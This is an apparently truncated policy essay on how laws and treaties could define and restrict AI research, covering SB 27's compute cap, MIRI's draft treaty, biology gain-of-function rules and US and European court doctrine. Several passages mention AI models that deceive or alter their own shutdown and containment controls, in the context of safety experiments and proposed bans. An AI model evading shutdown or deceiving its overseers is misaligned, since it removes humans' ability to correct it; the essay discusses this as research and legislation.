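SB 27 would require developers to publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The cap works only if these categories are reasonably distinct, but a single computing job can belong to all of them.

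Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of computing in a month. One job takes 50 of them. Customers send in a large batch of programming tasks at a discount, and AI agents attempt each task several times. The developer returns the best answers to the customers. It also checks every attempt for cheating, which is safety work, and keeps the successful attempts to train its next model. Of the other 950 units, 380 go to research, 470 to customers and 100 to safety.

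| How the company books the job | Research | Customers | Safety | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As research | 430 | 470 | 100 | 43% |
| As customer service | 380 | 520 | 100 | 38% |
| As safety | 380 | 470 | 150 | 38% |

If the cap were 40%, the company would break the law in the first row and comply in the other two, although its computers did the same work in all three. Classifying the job as safety would also raise the safety share from 10% to 15%, which would help the company if the emergency services office set a minimum for safety. Such a label is hard to refute because safety and capabilities research overlap.

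The company could also record the job accurately and increase the total. With 430 units of research, it would comply by adding 75 units of customer service, bringing the total to 1,075, of which 430 is 40%. Because the cap limits only research's share of the total, a developer that doubled its chips could double its research and report the same percentage.

Under a 40% cap, a laboratory without customers would have to use the remaining 60% for safety or leave the machines idle, while a company with a large consumer business could meet the same cap without changing anything. SB 27 does not use revenue to decide who is covered, which avoids a gap in other laws, but its cap would favour developers with sales.

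Lifland and colleagues report that the bill measures computing in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose a company owns 100 chips of one kind and 100 of another. They are equally useful for its research, but the manufacturer's rating for the second kind is twice as high. If the company counts rated operations and does all its research on the first kind, it reports a research share of 33%, or 100 out of 300. If it does all its research on the second kind instead, the share is 67%. Companies with a wider mix of chips have more room to change their reported share in this way, which Lifland and colleagues consider both unfair and easy to exploit.

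Similar problems arise in tax accounting, where companies have long had to divide costs between departments. Governments handle this by prescribing a method and auditing the results. SB 27 does not yet do enough of either. Independent verification of the reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit.

### Ways around the bill

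The cap and the wait apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues' first objection is that a company could avoid both by doing its research with new models just below that size. They think methods have improved so quickly that such a model could already outperform the older, larger models that would still be available under a wait of several months.

Whether this is right depends on how fast algorithms improve. At a threefold gain each year, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match one trained three months earlier with about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or one trained about two years earlier with 10^26. At the sixtyfold rate that Aaron Scher estimated, it would match a 10^26 FLOP model trained less than seven months earlier. Anthropic disclosed that many of its 2026 models took far less than 10^26 FLOP, which makes the gap look small even at the slower rate.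 Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, and the argument for doing so seems strong.

The same threshold affects which developers the bill covers. According to Lifland and colleagues, only spending on research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. If a developer spent $1.5 billion in a year, including $600 million on smaller models, only $900 million would count and the bill would not cover it.

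Research can also move to other companies. During the wait, a developer may sell access to its new model, and a start-up may immediately use it for AI research. The start-up's research would not count towards the developer's cap. If the start-up found a better training method, the developer could license it or buy the start-up. To prevent this, the bill would have to control what customers do with the model, which would bring thousands of small firms and university groups back under the law.

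Lifland and colleagues like the definition of the wait but find it somewhat vague. One example is the ban on using a model's output to "materially improve" training. If an employee asks the new model to explain a research paper and has a good idea the next day, it would be very hard to show whether the model's output led to the improvement, because logs would record only the conversation.

The penalties may also be too weak. The bill includes no criminal penalties. The Attorney General could seek court orders and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or an unspecified percentage of global annual revenue if that is higher. If legislators set the percentage very low, the fine for a year-long violation would be at most $365 million, a little over a third of the smallest research budget the bill covers.

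### Arguments over whether to pass it

Lifland and colleagues support the bill despite these problems because they believe time is short. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the same project, gives May 2027 as the median date for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, and the others expect it later that year. They estimate that SB 27 might, "quite optimistically", gain about a year. Governments could use that time to agree on longer-lasting limits, and researchers could use it for safety work. Apart from the exemption, their main worry is that the bill will slow AI progress too little and too late.

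They see the two limits as useful at different stages. The cap would take computing away from research immediately. The wait would matter more once AI did most of the research, because it limits how quickly each new model can help build the next. Even if training took no time, a company could complete only about four such rounds a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

Mowshowitz also endorses SB 27, though a year earlier he would have feared that officials would implement such a bill badly or too aggressively. He now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that the risk of a badly implemented law is worth taking. An imperfect definition is a minor problem for anyone who shares that forecast, but people who expect slower progress have more reason to spend another year on the wording.

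Mowshowitz reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about caps on a share of computing. Mowshowitz also expects critics to say that rules for frontier laboratories are regulatory capture that benefits those laboratories. He answers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage, since the meaningful restrictions apply only to them and their peers. That is a fair reply about small competitors, who would be free of the limits, but it does not address the advantage that a share-based cap gives to developers with many customers.

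Any single state's attempt to slow research faces other objections. Ginns and colleagues argue that a moratorium works only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction accepts it and others can verify that they comply. SB 27 is milder than a moratorium, but research could still move to developers beyond California's reach. Congress might also intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it when California's bills appeared.

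### Bans and waiting periods

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a stricter federal bill in September 2026. It would prohibit recursive self-improvement and any model that altered its own basic goals, containment or shutdown controls without human direction, according to a summary reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026). The ban would end once federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity.

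Changing a shutdown control is much easier to identify than recursive self-improvement, because investigators could compare the control before and after. The planned criminal penalties mostly cover such identifiable acts. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to those who knowingly deploy an unauthorized system. This focus is sensible because nobody should face prison over a dispute about whether a 2% improvement was meaningful.

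Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company keeps the model out of research "aimed at making future models more capable" (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Safety and security staff may use it immediately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and describes the company's own steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

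| Proposal | What it would restrict | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| SB 27 | Using a new frontier model for the developer's own frontier research | Not yet specified |
| SB 11 | Self-improving AI | Temporarily |
| Khanna's planned bill | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own objectives or controls | Until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves |
| Anthropic's own rule | Using a model that advances the frontier to make future models more capable | 14 days |
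| Amodei's proposal for a law | Using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next one | 60 to 90 days |

The top score among Anthropic's unreleased models rose by 10.5 points on its capability index between August and November 2026. At a steady rate, a 14-day wait would keep researchers about 1.6 points behind the newest model, and a 90-day wait about 10 points.

Anthropic's rule uses the phrase "aimed at", so it depends on purpose. The company decides whether a model advances the frontier and what its researchers are aiming at. Under SB 27, what happens to the model's output would also matter, so the bill could apply to a safety team whose work turned out to improve training. This makes the law harder to evade, but a team could break it by making a discovery and then using it.

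### The optimizer study and the misbehaving model

SB 27's limits would not apply to a university group that halves the cost of training, because the group spends far less than $1 billion and has never trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. If the group's members find the method themselves, no definition of RSI covers it either, because no AI improved anything. Yet the method would have the same effect on a later frontier model if an AI agent had found it.

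If a covered developer ran the study, its 8 × 10^21 FLOP would count towards the research cap but would be less than 0.01% of a monthly total of 10^26. A cap on computing does not limit how valuable each experiment is, and a company short of computing would probably prioritize experiments that need little of it and have large benefits. The waiting period might delay the study if researchers wanted their newest model to search for the optimizer, but they could still use an older model or a new one below the threshold.

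The proposal of Ginns and colleagues would do better here. If an AI agent in a large company found the optimizer, people would have to approve the change to the training process before the agent could apply it to the next model. But the approval would come after the discovery, and the company's researchers would still know about the optimizer if it were refused.

SB 27 would hardly affect the safety laboratory that trains a small model to deceive. Its model is below the threshold, and even a covered developer could use its newest model to build such a test, because safety and security work is exempt from the wait. Khanna's ban could cause the laboratory more trouble. Suppose it studied how a model might evade shutdown by training a small one to alter its own shutdown control inside a sealed test environment. Read literally, the ban would apply to that model until an agency approved the experiment,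 even though the model can do almost nothing else.

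## Defining dangerous research by its content

None of the tests described so far covers the university group that halves the cost of training. A law could still cover the group by describing the research itself. The most detailed attempt is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe.

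Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China to postpone artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

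The drafters concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think the limits on training would fail without it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today will need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without asking permission. A single discovery could have the same effect sooner, and an approach to AI other than machine learning might need very few chips.

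### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four categories:

| Restricted research | Wording that narrows the category |
|---|---|
| Better methods for training general-purpose AI | They must "significantly increase" capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing it takes |
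| Training methods that spread the work across many sites or avoid the treaty's limits | They must make ASI possible outside monitored facilities, or serve specifically to evade the limits |
| Better ways to manufacture AI chips | None |
| Faster or more efficient AI chips | None |

The list is open-ended, because the article introduces it with the word "includes". The drafters added the chip categories partly because an illegal data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide. On their own, these categories cover any improvement to an AI chip, however slight. The opening words about material advances may narrow them, but the draft does not explain how those words apply to the categories.

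Research on a specific application is exempt if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities" towards superintelligence. Examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. The next paragraph of the article encourages such research, but only if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities at all. A project that made a model slightly more general, with no prospect of superintelligence, would therefore meet the first condition but not the second.

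A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The draft doesn't assign any of the four categories to either class, so a researcher couldn't tell from the treaty whether work on a new training method would lead to an inspection or a penalty.

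Scher and colleagues compare the division to the American agency that decides which nuclear information is secret under the Atomic Energy Act. The division would answer researchers' questions and could redraw the boundaries around restricted research and between controlled and prohibited work. If delay posed a security risk, the treaty's Director-General could change the scope of restricted research immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. This is much faster than California's procedure, which requires a new law. But a research project usually lasts longer than thirty days, so a group could start a legal study, have to stop a week later, and be free to resume the following month.

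### Testing the words

To decide whether research would "materially advance toward ASI", an official needs some measure of how far away ASI is, and nobody has one. Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs because people have built bombs. Officials can't work out what a superintelligence needs in the same way, because no one has built one.

"Significantly increase" requires a point of comparison, and the choice can greatly change the result. In their study of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use a mixture-of-experts design. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, an older type of network, but is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, which makes the rate of progress zero. Two officials could therefore assess the same models and disagree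 in good faith about whether there had been a significant increase.

Measuring discoveries separately can also greatly overstate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations one at a time, multiplying the individual gains implied a 21.7-fold saving in compute. The actual saving from all of them together was 7.9-fold.

The draft also sets no threshold for "dramatically reduce". If training costs fall threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, halving them equals about seven and a half months of ordinary progress. Their example of a sudden jump is the transformer, which they credit with a 7.2-fold saving, or around two years of progress. The university group's optimizer falls between the two, and a reasonable official could classify it either way.

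The exemption for specific applications has a different weakness, which is that it can cover methods that later prove useful for general-purpose AI. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Translation is a specific application, so the project would have had a good claim to the exemption. The transformer then became the basis of nearly all general-purpose language models. Byte-pair encoding, a common way of dividing text into tokens, also entered the field through research on translation. The exemption makes more sense for finished systems than for methods. A program that reads X-rays cannot write software, but the method used to train it may also work for a chatbot.

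The wording may also miss research that the drafters want to stop. They explain in their notes that the ban must cover better algorithms for running a model as well as for training it, but the first category mentions only training. A technique that helped a trained model reason for longer would be covered only if an official thought it met the general test of a material advance towards ASI.

### Approved methods and presumed aims

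Two other parts of the draft make these vague terms less important. One is a list of approved AI techniques, the only ones that would be allowed in training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The list would cover network designs, optimizers, data selection, reinforcement learning algorithms and more. Developers would submit their code before a run, and American and Chinese inspectors would check it against the list.

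Developers could use only methods on the list, so an inspector would not have to predict where an unfamiliar method might lead. Most errors would therefore be delays to harmless new methods awaiting approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that a public description of dangerous algorithms might reveal valuable secrets. The list partly avoids this problem because it would describe only methods that officials consider safe. Companies would still have to disclose their own unpublished methods to the technical body or stop using them in large runs.

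Someone would also have to decide when a method is new. Optimizers have adjustable settings, and a developer might get much of the benefit of a new optimizer by changing the settings of an approved one. The draft lets the technical body approve "small modifications" in advance, which helps with routine adjustments, but it doesn't define "small." Officials would still have to judge the danger of a method before adding it to the list, even though inspectors would not.

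MIRI's definition also presumes intent. If a developer exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorization, Article II treats it as trying to create superintelligence. For example, if a company secretly trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and claimed it was for customer service, nobody would have to disprove that claim. The developer could not rebut the presumption, whereas the EU lets developers rebut its presumption about large models.

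Both devices apply only to training runs large enough for the treaty to limit, so they don't stop a researcher from developing a method in small experiments and keeping it for later.

### How much computing a discovery takes

Many important methods did come from small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they build on. For each one, Barnett, who also works at MIRI, went back to the paper that introduced it. He added up the operations used to train every model in that paper and recorded the total speed of the hardware. Some examples, with the speed converted into H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, show the range:

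| Innovation | What it does | Total operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 | Less than 0.1 |
| AdamW | Optimizer | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a standard calculation without changing the result | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 51 |
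| FP8-LM | Trains with less precise numbers | 1.1 × 10^23 | 16 |

About half of the innovations needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. Capping total operations at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would also have allowed about half of them. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A cap on operations would stop different research from a cap on chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations to develop, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can test them without training a whole model. But several of these needed dozens or hundreds of chips at once.

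The finding about eight H100s is less certain than it sounds. Barnett's table gives a hardware figure for only 23 of the innovations, 13 of which fall below the limit. Ten of the 13 innovations without a hardware figure took more than 10^22 operations, so they probably used larger machines, and the true share of innovations below the limit may be less than half. The estimates also exclude failed experiments, later tests on bigger models, reinforcement learning and the secret methods of closed companies. However, few of these researchers had much reason to economize, and they could probably have used less computing power if the law had required it.

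The compute used to develop each innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost no operations. If that growth continued, the median would reach 10^24 operations in 2028, and a cap would have more effect.

Gundlach and colleagues provide a stronger reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. They trained transformers and LSTMs with at most 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. They estimate by extrapolation that the original transformer's advantage had grown to 352-fold at the scale of the larger training runs of 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

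So a group with a few chips might find an important method but see only a small part of its value. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods could perform worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones. They extrapolate far beyond the models they trained, and they warn that the exact multiples are sensitive to small errors in the measured trends.

The transformer illustrates both findings. Its inventors used less computing power than a tenth of one H100, so no plausible limit on research computing would have stopped them. But its full importance became clear only in much larger models. This suggests that the treaty's ban on large training runs would partly serve the purpose of its research ban, because researchers could not find out which of their small-scale discoveries were valuable. For the same reason, officials in 2017 could only have guessed whether the transformer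 would "significantly increase" capability.

### The boundary that verification assumes

MIRI's researchers recognize that the definition needs more work. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated how ready various measures were for use. They gave compute thresholds a "high" rating, but gave defining and prohibiting research on algorithmic progress a "medium", meaning it would take significant effort to put into practice.

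A year later, Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examined how governments could check that others were obeying a research ban. The paper starts from MIRI's treaty but is "agnostic" about what the ban should cover, which it treats as out of scope. It uses "restricted research" more narrowly than the treaty does, to mean only prohibited work.

The number of researchers to monitor also depends on what the ban covers. Scher expects thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to monitor. That is plausible if the ban covers only frontier training methods, since the treaty's drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. But the main chip companies employ around a million people. Although only some of them do research, Article VIII's chip categories could cover many more people than a ban on training methods would.

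Scher also guesses that criminalization would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. The guess is most reasonable for research that everyone knows is illegal. If the boundary were unclear, cautious scientists would probably give up harmless projects while bolder ones continued dangerous work and argued that it was allowed. Scher acknowledges that the effects of research are hard to predict, and that a ban's definition of prohibited experiments affects how easily inspectors could recognize them.

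### Four definitions in biology

The United States has been trying for years to define dangerous gain-of-function research by its content. Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other pathogen new properties, and sometimes makes it more contagious or deadlier. The government has changed its definition of the work that needs special control three times since 2017.

The 2017 rules required a special review only for pathogens with a high fatality rate. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2022), government advisers wanted to extend the review because Covid had devastated the world despite killing a small share of those it infects. The rules also did not cover some experiments without federal funding. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* reports that Boston University counted one of its disputed studies among these.

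In 2024 the government replaced the somewhat vague term "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explains. The new policy covered more experiments than the old one but fewer than a proposal from the previous year, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for tighter control, gave it an A minus and found it much clearer than the earlier guidance (quoted in Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

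A year later, an executive order from President Trump revived the old term as "dangerous gain-of-function research", with a broader definition, and suspended federally funded projects that might qualify. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that several experts considered the wording so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies. The suspensions partly supported this criticism. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) counts 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen also stopped. The order called for detailed rules within months, but Reason (2025) found that the deadlines had passed without any.

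In July 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued new rules that define dangerous life science research by two conditions. An experiment must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The government won't fund research that meets both conditions. If a project might turn out to meet them, an independent panel must review it first. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the policy is based on the possible consequences of research, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens.

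A laboratory can usually judge whether an experiment is likely to produce one of the seven outcomes. The condition about societal consequences keeps the policy from covering much ordinary research, but it is much harder to apply in advance. Lipsitch thinks the result could be anything "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. 虎嗅网 reports that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters the policy was intended to chill all infectious disease research.

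Article VIII combines the same two elements, a fairly concrete list of research and an open-ended judgment about where the research might lead. AI regulators would have a harder task because the danger of a better optimizer lies in a model that someone else may train years later, whereas a dangerous pathogen already exists in the laboratory that made it. Even in biology, the fourth definition is not yet fully in operation. Federal agencies have until January 2027 to issue guidance, and the 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review panel are in place.

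The biology policy has one feature worth copying, which is that scientists must keep assessing their work as it proceeds. If it may have become prohibited research, they must stop immediately and notify officials within 24 hours. This continued assessment makes the initial prediction less important. A laboratory that fails to recognize and report such a result can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years, though that threat would have little effect on an AI company that doesn't depend on federal grants. MIRI's draft has a looser version, which requires each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries.

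### The optimizer study and the protein model

Article VIII probably covers the optimizer study. The group has improved a method for training general-purpose AI, and an official could reasonably call halving the cost dramatic. The treaty's other limits would not apply. The group has eight chips, fewer than the 16 H100s at which monitoring begins, and all its experiments together take 8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than the 10^22 at which a single run needs approval. A study this small is realistic. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind AdamW, the optimizer that the developers of both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, took about 1/450 as much compute.

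The group could not know at the outset that it was doing restricted research. Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer saved less than a factor of two, so halving the cost would be a surprisingly good result. Officials might also struggle to confirm it. In those experiments, Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, had about the same advantage over an older optimizer at every model size tested, which suggests that a gain in small models could carry over to large ones. But another team made most of Adam's advantage disappear by choosing better settings for the older method. The Research Controls division might have to repeat the study to establish whether the new optimizer halved the cost.

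If the division missed the study altogether, the list of approved methods would still keep the new optimizer out of any lawful run above 10^22 FLOP. This is the most useful part of MIRI's approach, because it limits the damage from a discovery that nobody recognized in time. The list would not apply to runs that a developer hid or to smaller runs, where a model trained with just under 10^22 FLOP could now match one that used to take almost twice as much.

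The biology company's protein model raises the opposite problem. Article VIII would not restrict the research, because drug discovery is an exempt application. But the treaty's training limits apply to all AI, and ESM3, a real protein model, already took about 10^24 FLOP to train. If the company trained a larger one without permission, it would be presumed under the treaty to be trying to build a superintelligence, even though its model cannot hold a conversation. The company could ask for an exception, which the technical body may grant for medical technology and other uses it considers safe, but either the United States or China could veto it.

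A protein model could still be dangerous if it helped someone design a toxin or a virus. MIRI's definition of restricted research does not cover that danger because the definition concerns general ability. The American biology policy does not prohibit purely computational research either, even when the software designs new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign institution or person on a government list of concerns. Otherwise, the policy would apply only when a federally funded laboratory proposed to make one of the designs.

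## What courts require of a definition

Anyone subject to a law on dangerous research can challenge it in court, and a poor definition gives them several ways to win. An American judge may find that the definition is too vague to obey, that it censors speech, or that an agency wrote it without authority from Congress. European judges also consider whether the wording is clear enough. Of the definitions described so far, those that describe the content of research are the most likely to fail these tests.

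### Laws too vague to obey

The US Constitution bars the government from punishing people under a law so unclear that they have to guess what it forbids. In *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required contractors to pay the "current rate" of wages in the locality. Several rates were current, and nobody could say where the locality ended. In later decisions, courts also objected that an unclear law lets police and prosecutors choose whom to pursue.

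How clear a law must be depends on what it does. The US Supreme Court explained this in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), where it upheld a town's rule requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Judges accept more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can take legal advice or ask the regulator what a rule means. They also accept more if the penalties are civil rather than criminal, or if the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing. They are strictest about laws that might discourage people from speaking.

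California's SB 27 would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge with a phrase like "materially improve", because it regulates large companies and has no criminal penalties. Its fine of $1 million a day might make a judge less forgiving. Courts would apply the strictest version of the test to a law that made it a crime to publish methods that "significantly increase" AI capability, a phrase from MIRI's definition of restricted research.

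*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is closer to the problem of dangerous research because the law in that case also depended on an estimate of risk. One clause lengthened the sentences of people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the typical form of each crime and decide whether it was risky enough, regardless of what the defendant had done. The Supreme Court struck the clause down after nine years of inconsistent results, but added that phrases such as "substantial risk" are usually acceptable when a court applies them to real conduct.

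A definition that depends on facts about a particular project, such as the computing and data it uses and who can use the results, is therefore legally safer than one that depends on how dangerous optimizer research generally is. But most of the danger from a better optimizer comes from what other people do with it later, so a judge who had to assess that danger would again be imagining a typical case.

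The European equivalent is the principle of legal certainty. The EU's Court of Justice requires rules to be clear and precise, with foreseeable effects, and is stricter about rules that cost people money. In *Gondrand Frères* (1981) it held that a taxpayer must be able to know "without ambiguity" what the law requires. European courts more often interpret an unclear provision than strike it down.

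The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, accepts that no law can be perfectly certain and that people may need a lawyer to understand one. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling medicines without a pharmacist's licence argued that the definition of a medicine was unclear. French courts had disagreed about products such as vitamin C, but he lost, partly because the human rights court expected someone running a business to take special care over legal risks. Under this approach, a frontier laboratory with a large legal department would have little chance of winning with the same argument, though eight researchers in a university would have a better case.

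### Secrecy and free speech

Even a clear definition can be unconstitutional in the United States if it restricts speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers this problem for two policies: classifying dangerous AI research, which would make it illegal to publish without permission, and licensing the release of AI models. It concludes that both are possible but that classification would be much harder to defend.

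The difficulty is that courts presume prior restraints, meaning government acts that stop speech before publication, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurring opinion that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Later judges have used those words as the test, although they were not part of the Court's own short ruling.

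The case also shows that labelling research secret is not enough to block its publication. The Pentagon Papers were already classified, and the government still had to ask a court to stop the newspaper from printing them.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. A scheme that stopped researchers from publishing would then have to meet Stewart's test, and they doubt it could without hard evidence of the danger. A ban on publishing an optimizer that halves the cost of training would be unlikely to pass, because publishing it harms nobody directly.

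The government could instead prosecute people who leak classified research. But proving in open court that a document contains a dangerous secret may mean revealing more of the secret, so officials often settle for firing the leaker.

### Bernstein and the encryption code

The leading case on technical research as speech concerned Snuffle, an encryption method that Daniel Bernstein wrote in the early 1990s as a graduate student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. At the time, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. Its Munitions List covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy", and the State Department told Bernstein that he needed an arms export licence. Posting the code online, or discussing it at a conference with foreigners present, could count as exporting it.

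Bernstein sued, arguing that he could not teach or publish his own work without the government's permission. In 1996 a federal district court agreed that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. The government moved encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, and the case continued.

In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one, in large part because of how the rules were written. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. There was no deadline for deciding an application referred to the President, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court.

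The panel limited its ruling to source code, which cryptographers use to explain ideas to one another, and excluded object code, which only machines read. Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, discuss and teach them. It probably does not protect a model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that nobody reads as an argument. This reasoning is persuasive for a commercial model but less so for a small model that a scientist posts with a paper, because other scientists may study its weights to check the findings.

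*Bernstein* does not bind any court today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Other appeals courts have since agreed that source code is partly speech, but they have let the government regulate what the code does.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

The best precedent for secrecy comes from nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy. Data that fits this definition is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without an official having to classify it, unless the government has declassified it.

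The definition of restricted data is unusually broad. Ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, but restricted data can come from a private citizen or a university. Anyone who passes it on commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Howard Morland had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and unclassified sources, then written the article. At the government's request, federal judge Robert Warren blocked its publication. He reasoned that people killed in a nuclear war could no longer exercise their freedom of speech.

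Warren did not believe the article was a recipe that anyone could follow, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. This helps the case for restricting AI research, because a published training method would also do harm by speeding up someone else's project. But everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb did, while Mark and Scher note that nobody has demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction.

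The injunction lasted about six months and did not keep the information secret. While an appeal was pending, another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether Warren was right or whether "born secret" is constitutional. A government that cited *The Progressive* would be relying on one district judge's ruling about a weapon that already existed.

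The nuclear definition was also easier to write than one for AI would be. A physicist can usually tell whether a calculation concerns bomb design, but the uses of AI research can be harder to foresee. In 2017, for example, the transformer looked like an advance in machine translation.

### Why licensing models is safer

A licensing system can also be a prior restraint, but courts treat it more leniently if it has safeguards. Mark and Scher list four: clear standards for approval, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. The rules in *Bernstein* failed on most of these. A regulator that tested a finished model against published criteria, answered within a fixed time and accepted appeals would have a much better chance of surviving a legal challenge.

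The regulator would also benefit from examining something other than an idea. Courts have often upheld rules on software, including a ban on exporting a program that simulated nuclear reactors, by treating them as rules about what the software does. If a judge finds that a safety test does not depend on what a model says, the government only has to show that the test is substantially related to an important interest.

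A test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon is a test of text, and Mark and Scher accept that a court could call it a restriction on the content of speech. The rule would then have to be "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, restricting neither much more nor much less speech than that interest requires. Over-inclusion and under-inclusion, ordinarily policy defects, would become grounds for striking down the law. But the Supreme Court does not demand perfect tailoring. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it let the government ban even training in peaceful negotiation for designated terrorist groups, without proof that they were about to attack the United States. The same reasoning might support rules against AI help with biological weapons, but Mark and Scher expect some judges to find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

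So the law becomes easier to defend as it moves from research towards finished products. This is a problem for a government mainly worried about research, since requiring a licence to release models would not affect the university group and its optimizer. A limit on computing, such as SB 27's cap, is somewhere in between. It restricts how much computing a company can do, but does not stop anyone from publishing their findings.

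### Leaving the definition to an agency

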